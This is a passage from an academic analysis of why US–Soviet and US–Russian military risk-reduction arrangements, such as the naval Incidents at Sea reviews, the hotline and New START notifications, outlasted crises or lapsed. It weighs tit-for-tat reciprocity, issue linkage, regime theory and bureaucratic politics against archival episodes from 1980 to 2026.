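The Soviet side retaliates in the fourth encounter for something that never happened. The Americans see this as unprovoked and retaliate in the fifth, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Axelrod calls this an echo. Each navy now alternates between payoffs of 0 and 5, averaging 2.5 instead of the 3 it got before, and each believes it is only replying. Another misreading may stop the echo or turn it into mutual defection. If rare misreadings keep occurring, two tit-for-tat players eventually spend about a quarter of their time in each of the four possible outcomes and average 2.25.

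When Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1 per cent chance of misreading each move, tit-for-tat ran into a lot of trouble but still won, because many of the other programs were less forgiving and recovered less often. This result offers little reassurance for two navies, because they face only each other and a single misreading could set off retaliation that ends in a collision.

Forgiveness makes a cycle of retaliation die down. Axelrod recommends a reply slightly smaller than the provocation, and he cites a proposal by the defence scholar Richard Betts that NATO should move one American division to Europe for every three Soviet divisions mobilised. If Moscow then replied in the same proportion, its reply would be a ninth of its original move. The mathematicians Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund later studied a version of tit-for-tat in which the player sometimes ignores a defection. With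 Axelrod's payoffs and players who care a great deal about the future, it is best to ignore about one defection in three.

Overlooking too many defections invites abuse. A program that retaliated only after two defections in a row would have won Axelrod's first tournament had anyone entered it, averaging 532 points to tit-for-tat's 504. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second tournament, where it came twenty-fourth because some contestants had written programs that exploited forgiving opponents.

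Axelrod began his project believing that people should be slow to anger, but the tournaments changed his mind. If a player ignores defections, the other side learns that it can gain by defecting, and the player may later need a response so large that it causes more trouble. He therefore advised responding quickly but mildly, and thought Washington should respond early to Soviet steps that seemed designed to test the limits of arms agreements.

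Risk-reduction arrangements make that advice easier to follow. A navy can ask the other side's attaché what a ship was doing, or raise the matter at a yearly review, and so find out whether the act was a defection before responding. The hotline gives leaders the same chance. So reciprocity may keep these arrangements going, and the arrangements also help guard against its worst weakness, which is retaliation for something that wasn't a defection.

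### One game or many

Tit-for-tat describes two players in a single game, but Washington and Moscow dealt with each other on dozens of issues, and the strategy does not specify on which issue a government should answer a defection. If each issue is its own game, the US Navy responds only to Soviet conduct at sea, and an invasion of Afghanistan gives it no reason to cancel a naval meeting. If the whole relationship is one game, the invasion is a defection, and cancelling the meeting is a convenient way to punish it. Tit-for-tat can therefore lead to either the insulation or the collapse of a risk-reduction arrangement, and it predicts insulation only if both governments keep the arrangement separate from other issues.

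Axelrod uses the invasion of Afghanistan to illustrate a common dilemma. Business as usual might encourage further Soviet offences, while a substantial cut in cooperation might set off a cycle of retaliation. He does not specify which kinds of cooperation Washington should cut. The choice was awkward because, while a navy can answer a mock attack with another mock attack, Carter had no equivalent response to an invasion. Carter had to retaliate on other issues, by restricting grain sales, boycotting the Olympics and delaying ratification of an arms treaty. China faced a similar problem in 2022, when it suspended military and climate talks over an American politician's visit to Taiwan. Acts that a government can't answer in kind are therefore the most dangerous for arrangements on other issues.

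A government may also link issues deliberately, hoping that cooperation where it is easy will support cooperation where it is hard. A purely illustrative example shows when this works. In it, both sides defect for good after any defection. This punishment is harsher than tit-for-tat, but it simplifies the arithmetic because cooperation holds if w is at least (T − R)/(T − P). Issue A is risk reduction, where a side gains almost nothing by cheating and a breakdown does serious harm. Issue B is the wider rivalry, where a side gains a lot by cheating and a breakdown does less harm.

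| | T | R | P | S | Smallest w at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue A alone | 3.2 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 0.0625 |
| Issue B alone | 6 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 0.75 |
| A and B linked | 9.2 | 6 | 2 | −2 | about 0.44 |

Under linkage, a government that cheats on either issue loses cooperation on both, so if it cheats at all, it may as well cheat on both. The last row therefore adds up the payoffs from the two issues. The next table compares the total value of steady cooperation with that of cheating, at two values of w.

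| | w = 0.6: cooperate | w = 0.6: cheat | w = 0.3: cooperate | w = 0.3: cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue A alone | 7.5 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Issue B alone | 7.5 | 9.0 | 4.3 | 6.9 |
| A and B linked | 15.0 | 12.2 | 8.6 | 10.1 |

At w = 0.6, cooperation on risk reduction (issue A) is worth 4.3 points more than cheating, so it would survive by itself. Cooperation on the wider relationship (issue B) is worth 1.5 points less than cheating, so it would fail by itself. If the two issues are linked, the surplus on A covers the shortfall on B, and cooperation holds on both. At w = 0.3, the surplus on A falls to about 1.1 points and the shortfall on B grows to about 2.6. Linking the issues then makes cooperation fail on both, even though it would have survived on A alone.

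Economists know the helpful half of this result from the study of cartels. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) works out when competing in several markets makes it easier for firms to collude. A firm may hold back from undercutting its rival in one market because it fears a price war in all of them. In the simplest case, two identical markets don't make collusion easier, because if the threat of a price war is too weak to prevent undercutting in one, it is also too weak in the other.

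Firms of this kind can't do worse by meeting in more markets, because they can still treat each market separately. The harm at w = 0.3 arises only if a government links the issues even when linkage can't work, and a calculating government would separate them. This gives reciprocity theorists a reason to expect insulation in the worst years. Once the wider relationship can't be saved, threatening to cancel the naval talks won't improve it, and carrying out the threat only adds the risk of a collision. Linkage is more tempting when relations are middling and a little extra pressure might be enough to improve them.

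The relative size of the issues also matters. Linking a small arrangement to a large rivalry does little to sustain cooperation in the rivalry and can easily end the arrangement, because the threshold under linkage is an average of the separate thresholds, weighted by each issue's T − P. If all the payoffs in the wider rivalry were ten times larger, the linked threshold would rise from 0.44 to about 0.70. Linkage would then help cooperation in the rivalry only when w was between 0.70 and 0.75, and it would endanger risk reduction at every value from 0.0625 up to 0.70.

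American policy in the 1970s is a rough parallel. From 1969, Henry Kissinger tried to make progress on arms and trade depend on Soviet help elsewhere, including in Vietnam, a policy known as linkage. Congress went further in 1974 by tying normal trade terms to freer emigration from the Soviet Union, chiefly for Jews. The United States got neither the trade agreement, which Moscow rejected in January 1975, nor the emigration it wanted, since Jewish emigration that year was well below its 1973 level. Other things had also changed, including the October 1973 war, so the case illustrates the danger of linkage but does not prove that linkage caused the whole decline.

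Governments can only estimate w, and some politicians prefer linkage for reasons the model leaves out. For example, voters may be disgusted to see their admirals toasting an enemy's admirals, regardless of how that affects the risk of a collision. The two governments also have to agree on where one issue ends and another begins. If Moscow sees an American act as part of the naval relationship and Washington sees it as a message about something else, each can punish the other while believing that it is keeping the issues separate.

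### Equivalent moves and general good faith

The boundary is clearest when the two sides trade equivalent moves. Keohane, in *Reciprocity in international relations* (1986), called this specific reciprocity, in which named partners exchange things of equal value in a strict sequence. For example, one country cuts its tariff on a product because another has just cut its own. Under diffuse reciprocity, equal value and strict order matter less, the partner may be a whole group, and favours are expected to balance out over time. Keohane drew the distinction because students of trade, social exchange and game theory were using "reciprocity" to mean different things.

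Reciprocity between the navies was largely specific. In the mutual adjustments that Lehman described in 1983, each side responded only to the other's conduct at sea. Under diffuse reciprocity, governments respond to each other's conduct overall, so an invasion counts against cooperation on every issue. Specific reciprocity should therefore better protect an arrangement from disputes elsewhere. Its drawback is that responding to every slight is more likely to turn one mistake into a cycle of retaliation, while governments that practise diffuse reciprocity can overlook a mistake.

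Détente mixed the two kinds, and the looser bargain caused much of the disappointment. At the Moscow summit of May 1972, the two governments signed arms agreements and the Basic Principles of Relations, a general declaration about restraint and equality. Weber (1990), in *Realism, detente, and nuclear weapons*, notes that Soviet leaders described the declaration as the most important achievement of the period, while American leaders emphasized the arms agreements and did not consider the declaration particularly significant. Gerard Smith, the chief American arms negotiator, still expected Moscow to show more restraint in building missiles than the text required. When Kissinger shut the Soviets out of Middle East diplomacy after the October 1973 war, Moscow complained that he had broken the understandings of détente. Each side thought the other had taken more than its share, and no text or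 yearly meeting could settle what the shares were.

The New START dispute is an example of specific reciprocity. When Washington withheld its own notifications under the treaty in 2023, it called this a countermeasure meant to bring Russia back into compliance, and it did not withhold launch notices under the 1988 agreement. The response matched Russia's violation but did not bring Russia back into compliance, so punishment can stay within one issue without restoring cooperation on it.

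### Arrangements with little to punish

Reciprocity counters the temptation to cheat, but some arrangements may create very little temptation. Writers on cooperation distinguish several games by how the players rank the outcomes.

| Game | Ranking of payoffs | What cooperation needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | A credible reply to cheating | Limits on weapons |
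| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | Assurance that the other side will cooperate | Mutual restraint that both sides really prefer |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | A rule about who gives way | Ships on converging courses |
| Coordination | Each side does best by matching the other | A shared convention | Common signals and equipment |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | A change in what at least one side wants | Talks that one side hopes will fail |

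Stein (1990) distinguishes collaboration from coordination in *Why Nations Cooperate*, reprinting a 1982 article with slight changes. Governments need to collaborate when they share an interest in an outcome that each would be tempted to undermine. They then have to define cheating and be able to spot it, which is why the SALT agreements had such detailed compliance provisions. Coordination is enough when governments mainly want to avoid the same bad outcome and need to settle on one of several ways to do so. Stein's examples include driving on the same side of the road and using English as a common language for international air traffic. A driver on the wrong side gains nothing and may die, so other drivers don't need to threaten retaliation.

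Stein's chapter does not discuss the hotline, but the hotline fits his account of coordination well. In 1963 the two governments had to agree on a route, machines, codes and languages. Each arranged to send messages in its own language and supplied the other with the coding tapes needed to read them. A government that later stopped operating its end would save a few salaries but lose its best way to explain an accident. Cheating would bring no net gain, so T would be no higher than R. The numerator of both of Axelrod's fractions would then be zero or negative, and the arrangement would be stable at any value of w. This explains how the hotline could survive the worst years of the Cold War without either side threatening to retaliate if the other switched it off.

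Reciprocity may help to keep the messages honest, though the governments hardly need it to keep the machines running. A leader in a crisis may be tempted to bluff or lie over the line, and a government that catches him will trust his later messages less.

The naval agreement combines several of these games. The rules on signal flags and lights solve a coordination problem, because no captain gains by using a code that the other ship cannot read. Two ships on converging courses are closer to a game of chicken. Stein notes that players can solve chicken by agreeing who gives way or by both accepting their second-best outcome, and that the second solution needs assurances against cheating. Mock attacks and close surveillance come nearest to a prisoner's dilemma, since they give crews practice and produce intelligence, so the rules on them are the ones a navy has to defend by answering breaches.

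A government can also cooperate more readily when a rival's cheating would do it little harm. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that a state which can survive being exploited need not defect out of fear, because it can wait to see what the other side does and then respond. He contrasts Britain after the Napoleonic Wars, which was protected by the sea and not much worried by minor changes on the Continent, with Austria, which had strong neighbours and could not wait for an aggressor to reveal himself. A navy whose ship is harassed for a day is in Britain's position because it can respond the next day, whereas a country that disarms alone may be unable to respond if its rival cheats.

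A milder S makes cooperation safer, but it also softens the punishment for a player who cheats and then makes amends. Harassment that does little harm is therefore easy to forgive but hard to deter. In Axelrod's example, raising S from 0 to 0.5 raises the minimum w that tit-for-tat needs from 0.67 to 0.8.

Stein also explains why two states might cooperate in one area while they fight in another. Their mix of interests differs between areas, so they may face a coordination problem over radio frequencies and a severe conflict over territory. That mix can also change over time. As the number of states grew and the radio spectrum filled up, governments that feared getting no frequency became willing to risk interference, and called for planned allocation to replace first come, first served. A risk-reduction arrangement that needs no policing today could need it later if one side finds an advantage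 in breaking it.

All of these games assume that each government cares about its own results. As Stein recognises, a government that cares only about doing better than its rival is playing a different game. With Axelrod's payoffs, the gap between the players is zero whether both cooperate or both defect, so such a government sees no benefit in mutual cooperation and tit-for-tat cannot reward it for cooperating. Taken literally, such a purely relative view is implausible, because it implies that the government would be indifferent to a collision that sank one ship from each side.

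### Evidence from US–Soviet relations

In their 1990 book *Three-Way Street*, Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman tested for reciprocity in relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China from the late 1940s to the late 1980s. Their event data came from news reports of what one government did to another, with each act scored from friendly to hostile. They used vector autoregression, a statistical method, to estimate how each country's behaviour depended on its own past behaviour and on that of the others. They found that Washington and Moscow tended to answer cooperation with cooperation and hostility with hostility. They also found a good deal of inertia, meaning that each government's past conduct helped predict its present conduct, much as Allison's account of routines would suggest.

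Because it covers a long period, this is better evidence for reciprocity in general than any single episode would be. It is weak evidence about insulation, because the scores combine all the issues. A grain embargo and a cordial naval review in the same month both go into one figure for American behaviour towards the Soviet Union. The pattern could therefore look the same whether the governments kept each quarrel within its own field or answered an offence in one field by retaliating in another.

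Statistics on behaviour also cannot establish what either government wanted. *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* (Evangelista, 1990) examines a case in which those aims mattered more than the sequence of moves. On 10 May 1955 the Soviet Union proposed a disarmament plan that accepted important Western terms, and the two sides seemed close to agreeing on the main points, but the talks produced no agreement. Someone applying tit-for-tat might attribute the failure to a missed signal or to a Soviet concession that Washington did not return in time.

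Evangelista studied declassified records of the National Security Council, the Pentagon and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, including a June 1955 memorandum by Defense Secretary Charles Wilson that was released in full only in July 1989, after he requested a review. He concluded that the United States did not favour an agreement at the time. The game was deadlock, so no sequence of Soviet concessions could have produced cooperation unless American preferences changed. Any arrangement that depends on reciprocity has the same limit, because a threat to stop cooperating does not deter a government that would rather not cooperate.

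Evangelista also objected that tit-for-tat treats each government as a single player and ignores domestic pressure to arm. In 1954 and 1955 the State and Defense departments took different positions on arms control, so it mattered which officials were winning the argument. Whether a government links issues or keeps them apart may also depend on which officials choose the response. A navy would normally answer harassment at sea with a complaint at the next review, but a president or a defence secretary can answer an outrage on land by interfering with the review itself.

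Steve Weber's *Cooperation and Discord in U.S.–Soviet Arms Control* (1991) compares three cases: missile defences, missiles with several independently aimed warheads, and anti-satellite weapons. The two governments limited missile defences by treaty in 1972, but they let multiple warheads spread and never signed a treaty on anti-satellite weapons. Weber traced how each side's decisions affected the other's to find out which kinds of reciprocal strategy led to cooperation. He concluded that many of their strategies resembled tit-for-tat, but that only a type he called enhanced contingent restraint promoted cooperation. Roughly, a state that follows it holds back first and makes its further restraint depend on how the other side responds.

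Three cases from overlapping years can't settle which strategy works best, especially since the weapons differed in how useful they looked and how easily each side could monitor them. Still, the finding qualifies the tournament results, because a willingness to retaliate was evidently not enough. The anti-satellite talks also suggest that unfinished agreements are easy to abandon. The two governments held three rounds in 1978 and 1979 and did not resume them after the invasion of Afghanistan. Neither side had an agreement it could stop complying with, and Washington lost little at the time by dropping the talks.

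## Testing the four explanations on the same cases

The same crisis ended the anti-satellite talks but not the naval reviews, and all four explanations can account for both results. To tell the explanations apart, it helps to list what each predicts, including what officials would say in private when someone proposes cancelling a meeting.

| Explanation | What should last | What should break | What officials should say in private |
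|---|---|---|---|
| Security regimes | Older arrangements with specific rules and a procedure for complaints | Pledges without procedures; rules that one side openly rejects | "We would be in breach, and we might not get the agreement back" |
| Functionalism | Narrow technical work that both sides need | Work that spreads into politics or exists for show | "This is a professional matter, separate from the quarrel" |
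| Bureaucratic politics | Arrangements that a strong agency on each side runs and benefits from | Arrangements with a weak owner, or with a powerful opponent who takes notice | The owner agency argues for the meeting and its rivals argue against it |
| Tit-for-tat reciprocity | Arrangements in which each side answers breaches on the same issue | Arrangements that leaders use to punish conduct elsewhere | "If we stop, they will stop" |

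The last column, on officials' private arguments, is useful because the predictions in the other columns overlap so much. Every explanation in the table predicts that the naval agreement should outlast most US–Soviet cooperation, so its survival favours none of them. Their predictions about private arguments differ more. These arguments are imperfect evidence, since people use whatever they think will persuade their superiors, but they at least show what the writers thought would work.

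### Spring 1980

In the spring of 1980 the US Navy sent a tank landing ship, USS *Harlan County*, to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. According to Winkler, the United States alleged that the Soviets violated the naval agreement six times between 11 and 18 April. Navy officials protested to the Soviet naval attaché, Rear Admiral Sakulkin, following the procedure both sides had agreed on. Two more incidents followed on 20 and 26 April. The yearly review was due to open in Moscow on 12 May.

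The Pentagon's International Security Affairs office, which handled foreign policy for the Defense Secretary, had already considered delaying the meeting or moving it to Vienna because of Afghanistan. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the Navy's top officer, considered a delay because of the incidents at sea. On 29 April Vice Admiral S. R. Foley wrote to David McGiffert, the assistant secretary who ran International Security Affairs, recommending that he approve a ninety-day postponement if Hayward wanted one.

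The approval never came. M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, argued that the Soviets could call a postponement a breach and say that the two sides had to renegotiate the agreement. He also pointed out that the review was the place to seek redress for violations, so the eight incidents were a reason to attend. His argument won, and two weeks later the American delegation complained in Moscow about the treatment of the *Harlan County*.

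This fits poorly with a simple bureaucratic account, in which the owner agency defends its arrangement against outsiders. The head of the owner agency was considering delay, and a lawyer made the winning case for holding the meeting. A defender of the theory could say that Hayward wanted to protect the agreement by penalising the Soviets for breaking it. He may have, but a theory that counts both attendance and absence as defending the agreement is open to Bendor and Hammond's objection.

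Reciprocity theorists can explain why people wanted to postpone the review. Hayward was considering delay as a naval response to Soviet conduct at sea, while the civilians were considering it as a response to an invasion. The Americans instead went ahead with the review and raised their complaint there, which is close to the quick, mild response that Axelrod recommended.

Cifrino's reasoning fits regime theory best. He assumed that an existing agreement was easier to keep than to replace, and that a complaints procedure was most valuable when the parties had complaints. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the theory in the agreement's history, because the text and its procedure seem to have changed a decision. But a lawyer would be expected to make a legal argument anyway, and McGiffert's office may have had other reasons for letting the meeting go ahead.

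In Moscow, the Soviet delegates repeatedly pointed out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan, which is almost exactly the functionalist argument. But the same officers were annoyed when the Americans declined lavish entertainment outside the capital. Discussing safe distances between ships didn't require that entertainment, so they evidently wanted something from the visit besides technical work.

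### The reviews of 1981 to 1984

Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned against détente, took office in January 1981. The Reagan Library's *Navy* folder on the Soviet Union contains his officials' memos from that April about whether to hold the next review. On 17 April L. Paul Bremer, the State Department's executive secretary, told the national security adviser, Richard Allen, that his department supported a Pentagon proposal to invite the Soviets to Washington in May. Bremer wrote that the agreement served American interests and had strong support in the Defense Department. He said it had dramatically reduced dangerous incidents and let the navies raise problems quickly, and that the talks had taken place every year regardless of the state of US–Soviet relations. In 1980 the Americans had cut the meeting from ten days to five and dropped the usual goodwill tour, and Bremer proposed doing the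 same in 1981.

Four days later Chris Shoemaker, of the National Security Council staff, advised Allen to agree. He passed on the views of Dennis Blair, a naval officer who had followed the talks from the start and attended one session. Blair called the talks the only standing channel between the two navies, and said that the Soviets valued them more than the Americans did, as "a membership badge in the superpower navy club". Shoemaker himself added that the talks were limited in scope and that it was desirable to keep some public contact with Moscow.

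Within a few paragraphs, the officials used arguments that fit most of the explanations in the table. Bremer's appeal to an unbroken record sounds like regime theory, and Shoemaker's remark about limited scope sounds like functionalism. The Pentagon proposed the meeting and a naval officer vouched for it, as bureaucratic politics predicts. Blair's comment about the membership badge also supports Winkler's suggestion that the Soviet Navy valued the prestige, though Blair was an American guessing at Soviet motives. Nobody warned that Moscow would retaliate if Washington cancelled. The simplest argument, that the agreement served American interests, doesn't belong to any one of the four theories.

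A department proposed what it had done the year before, another concurred, and a staff member drafted a reply for Allen to sign. This process fits Allison's routines model. The new administration was openly hostile to Moscow, yet it continued the talks, and there is no sign in these memos that the president had to think about them.

The later reviews were also modest. In 1982 Weinberger barred the American delegation from overnight travel outside Moscow. He evidently knew about the talks by then, but he restricted the visit without interfering with the meeting. Three weeks after the 1983 review, Lehman praised the agreement and gave examples of changed practices.

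The two navies also kept their complaints private. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, the office of the U.S. Navy's top officer had a special stamp for papers that only Americans and Soviets were allowed to see. Peter Schoette, an American diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s, remembered a Soviet admiral admitting that one of his pilots had violated the agreement and promising to punish the pilot. Schoette thought this was unheard of in arms control talks.

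If Schoette's memory is right, the admiral's admission is better evidence that a rule was working than a fall in the number of incidents would be. It is the kind of admission that Kratochwil and Ruggie looked for, and it would also have removed the need for retaliation. But the admiral probably could not have made it in front of reporters, so functionalists can fairly claim that the privacy of a professional meeting helped.

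### The missed meeting of 1985

In 1985 Weinberger again ordered a meeting without the usual social events, and this time the Soviets stayed away. They had come to Washington for a pared-down review in 1981, so the missing social events alone don't explain their absence. The earlier cuts were meant to show general disapproval of Soviet policy, but in 1985 American officials told reporters that the Pentagon was responding directly to Moscow's failure to apologise for Major Nicholson's death or compensate his family.

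In the Los Angeles Times editorial's slightly different account, Washington gave the Soviets no official reason, and Weinberger let his purpose be known only later. The newspaper opposed Weinberger, and it was guessing at his motives when it suggested that he may have bypassed the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, because he expected the Soviets to react badly.

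Reciprocity can explain the sequence fairly well. Weinberger punished an act on land by canceling part of a naval meeting, and the Soviets replied by canceling the rest. Once he had linked the two issues, the retaliation grew, because Moscow's reply did the navies more harm than his order had. The linkage also achieved little. The Soviets did not apologize until June 1988. By then relations were much better, and the Los Angeles Times reported that officers from both sides were two weeks away from inspecting each other's missile sites under a new treaty.

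The Navy protested, as bureaucratic politics predicts, but it lost, as Krasner would have predicted. The three decisions together suggest that the strength of the owner agency may have mattered less than how many offices had to agree before anyone could disrupt the routine. In 1980 a postponement needed approval from an office outside the Navy, and in 1981 the proposal for a meeting went through two departments and the White House staff. The meetings took place both times, but in 1985 one man acted alone and the meeting fell through.

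A rule that many offices must consent protects whatever happens if they fail to agree. When they disagreed about the naval review, another meeting still took place. Several agencies also shared control of the Standing Consultative Commission, but when they disagreed, its delegate in Geneva had nothing new to say. The damage to the commission is therefore consistent with the rule and not a counterexample to it.

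Functionalism explains the events of 1985 poorly, because a sentry's shooting in East Germany stopped talks between the two navies. Regime theory does somewhat better, because both governments agreed to look for another date and neither claimed that the rules at sea had stopped applying to it.

### The Russian record since 2014

All four explanations predate Russia's annexation of Crimea in March 2014, so scholars could not have shaped them to fit what followed. In that respect, the years since are a cleaner test.

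| Arrangement | What happened |
|---|---|
| Naval review | No meeting from November 2013 to June 2015; reviews then resumed |
| Notice of missile launches, under the 1988 agreement | Russia promised in February 2023 to continue |
| New START notifications | Continued through 2014 and the first year of the full-scale war in Ukraine; mostly stopped in 2023 |
| New START inspections | Stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic; Russia refused to resume them in August 2022 |
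| New START commission | Russia called off a meeting in Cairo in November 2022, the day before it was due to open |
| New START limits on weapons | Russia promised in 2023 to keep observing them; the treaty expired in February 2026 |
| New military lines | Opened in 2015 for air safety over Syria and in March 2022 to avoid clashes around Ukraine |

The naval review repeated the pattern of 1985. Washington suspended military contacts after Russia annexed Crimea, and the two navies did not meet again until a Russian delegation came to Naples in June 2015. By then a think tank had counted almost 40 potentially dangerous incidents between Russian and Western forces, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Talks on Avoiding Accidental Clashes* (2015). The review lapsed as the need for it was growing, and that need may also explain why it resumed after nineteen months, while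 relations were still very bad.

The rules did not stop every dangerous approach. In spring 2016, Russian jets buzzed an American destroyer, and another rolled over a US reconnaissance plane. Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, described these as rare hiccups in a 44-year-old accord. The navies met at Newport in July 2017 and in Washington in July 2019. They skipped 2020 because of COVID-19 (Defense Mirror, *U S Russian Navies Discuss Air Naval Interceptions*). They held another review in May 2021 (U.S. Navy, *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow*, 2021), nine months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

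Public evidence about the naval reviews since the invasion is limited, so messages sent through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers are a better test of the explanations during the war years. The same centres and staff handled New START notifications and launch notices, but in 2023 Russia stopped sending most of the New START notifications and kept sending launch notices. Functionalism does not explain the difference, because sending a form about a launch is no more technical than sending one about a bomber's movements. The strength of the owner agency does not explain it either, because each country's centre handled both kinds of message.

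*After New START* (2026) explains that the treaty's notifications reduced uncertainty about routine military movements, and its inspections let each side confirm the other's declared forces. Both helped in checking limits on weapons, which Moscow said it could no longer separate from American support for Ukraine. Launch notices, by contrast, keep each government from mistaking the other's test for an attack, a mistake that would benefit neither. They also had their own agreement, so Russia could suspend New START without affecting them.

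Russia used the channel at a very tense moment in November 2024, when it fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Pentagon said Russia had given brief notice through the risk reduction channel. The Kremlin's spokesman said the warning had gone out automatically half an hour before the launch, although Russia had no obligation to send one for a missile of that range. If the warning was automatic, the episode supports the routines model. It also fits self-interest, because Russia had strong reason to keep American officers from mistaking the missile for a nuclear attack.

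Reciprocity explains why Washington withheld its own New START notifications better than it explains the launch notices. Russian officials also spoke of reciprocity. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that in September 2025 the Kremlin offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for a year after it expired, without verification. President Donald Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but apparently did not reply before the deadline. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* reports that a few days after the treaty expired, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said Russia would respect the limits for as long as the United States did.

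So Moscow was willing to keep the limits without the notifications and inspections meant to build confidence in them. A regime theorist might conclude that the norm remained in force after its procedures stopped, but it is at least as likely that Russia, in the middle of an expensive war, did not want to pay for a larger nuclear force.

The new telephone lines over Syria and Ukraine count against the idea that hostility mainly prevents new arrangements and does not end existing ones. The two militaries set up both lines while relations were getting worse, because their aircraft or forces had started operating close together. However, a telephone line takes far less negotiation than rules for warships. Winkler, writing at the naval agreement's fiftieth anniversary in 2022, thought Russia's invasion of Ukraine might justify withdrawing from the agreement, but argued that its negotiators had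 designed it for such times.

### Three conditions from three older cases

Most of this evidence concerns arrangements that already existed. McDonnell (2023) asked more broadly when rival great powers can cooperate to manage nuclear risks. In *Working with the Adversary*, a study for the American research organisation CNA, he compared three attempts from the 1950s and 1960s, before regular arms control had begun, and asked the same seven questions about each.

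In July 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which the United States and the Soviet Union would exchange plans of their military installations and let each other photograph them from the air. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev rejected it that evening. The day before, Eisenhower had told the British privately that America would lose nothing, since the Russians already knew where its bases were. The Soviet Union would have revealed far more than it learned. Both sides were also trying to win over world opinion.

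The nuclear test moratorium began in 1958 and held for nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The United States had entered it wrongly believing that it could readily detect cheating. Eisenhower hoped that experts from the two countries would settle the technical facts, but the Soviet scientists, under political pressure, used their training to discredit the American arguments. This counts against Mitrany's belief that specialists facing the same problem will agree on the answer.

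McDonnell's successful case is the bargain of 1964 to 1966 that opened the way to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Washington had been planning a nuclear fleet with mixed NATO crews, and Moscow feared that it would bring West Germany closer to the bomb. The Americans dropped the plan, and the Soviets accepted the existing arrangements for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Neither side gained much advantage over the other. The two governments reached this bargain while hundreds of thousands of American troops were fighting a communist movement in Vietnam. In October 1966 Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko made clear that Moscow would pursue the treaty despite the war.

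McDonnell concludes that such cooperation is more likely to start and last under three conditions:

- policymakers do not think that it will help one side gain on the other;
- they are looking years or decades ahead;
- cheating is hard to hide.

Two of these are close to Axelrod's conditions for reciprocity, a long future and quick detection, and the one about relative gains comes from the realists. McDonnell also asked whether American agencies supported each attempt, but did not keep this among his three main factors. Its omission is mild evidence against the bureaucratic politics explanation, though support across a whole government differs from one agency's stake in an arrangement. He advises policymakers to separate possible areas of cooperation from other disputes, which Weinberger failed to do.

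The naval agreement meets all three conditions. A rule against mock attacks helps both navies about equally, their ships will keep meeting, and a captain can see a breach from his own bridge. New START met them less well by 2023. The treaty had three years left, and without inspections each side had one fewer way to check the other.

This fit is limited evidence. Cheating on Open Skies would have been obvious, since it would have meant refusing the flights, yet Open Skies failed at once. Making cheating hard to hide is therefore not enough for an arrangement to survive. Three cases are also very few to separate six possible causes. If a coin toss decided whether each cause was present in each case, any one cause would have a one in eight chance of matching all three outcomes, and the chance that at least one of the six matched would be about 55 per cent. McDonnell, like any historian, also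 knew the outcomes when he answered the questions, which could have influenced his answers.

### The simplest rival

All four theories have to do better than the simpler explanation realists prefer, that these arrangements lasted because both sides still gained from them and they required little of either side. A review meant one delegation travelling for a few days each year, while a collision between warships could kill sailors and perhaps start a fight.

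Redden and Saunders give three reasons why the superpowers signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. They feared that an incident might escalate, their navies had begun to watch each other in increasingly similar ways, and détente was under way. By 1980 détente had ended but the other two reasons remained, which accounts for the agreement's survival. The agreement also did not require much goodwill. The Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition?* argues, from American records of the negotiations, that both governments cared more about their own strategic and tactical aims than about a common problem. It argues that the agreement changed how they competed but did not reduce the tension between them.

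The plain explanation also accounts for the difference between launch notices and New START notifications, and for the new communication lines over Syria and Ukraine. It probably explains which arrangements last as well as any of the four theories does and needs fewer assumptions. Functionalism looks weakest in this comparison because the plain explanation already includes its best point, that narrow, urgent needs survive political quarrels.

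The mutual-interest explanation does worse on the interruptions. In June 1985 both governments said that the naval talks were in their mutual interest, but the talks did not take place. It is fair to reply that missing one meeting did little harm, but that does not explain why this meeting failed when the one after the Korean airliner was shot down went ahead. The difference depends on two facts that the bureaucratic politics and reciprocity explanations take into account: Weinberger could act alone, and he tied the visit to a demand on another subject.

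The near-postponement of 1980 is also hard to explain by interests alone. The Navy had the most to gain from a meeting about the *Harlan County*, yet its leaders were considering a delay. The argument that prevailed was about what would happen to the agreement if Washington missed a date both sides had accepted. Regime theory explains only a small decision here, but an agreement may not last long if its members skip meetings whenever they are angry.

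Explanations based on interest can also be circular. If an arrangement survives, one can always say that both sides must have gained from it, and if it ends, that one of them must have stopped gaining. As with functionalism, the solution is to ask beforehand what each side would lose if the arrangement ended. By that measure, the launch notices look likely to survive. The answer for New START was less clear even before 2023, because some officials in each country thought the limits favored the other side.

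### What so few cases can settle

Every theory here predicts that the naval agreement would probably survive a crisis, so each further survival does little to help us choose between them. Suppose a review has a 90 per cent chance of going ahead in a bad year under regime theory and an 85 per cent chance under the plain explanation. If the two theories start out equally likely, six reviews going ahead would favour regime theory by only about 1.4 to 1. A single event with a 60 per cent chance under one theory and a 20 per cent chance under the other would shift even odds to 3 to 1. The percentages are invented, but they show why Cifrino's argument and the missed meeting of 1985 deserve more attention than a long list of meetings that took place.

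The six reviews were not independent tests, because an unbroken record of meetings can help keep talks going for a while, whatever started them. When Bremer told Allen in 1981 that the talks had taken place every year, the decision to go to Moscow in 1980 became a reason to hold the next meeting.

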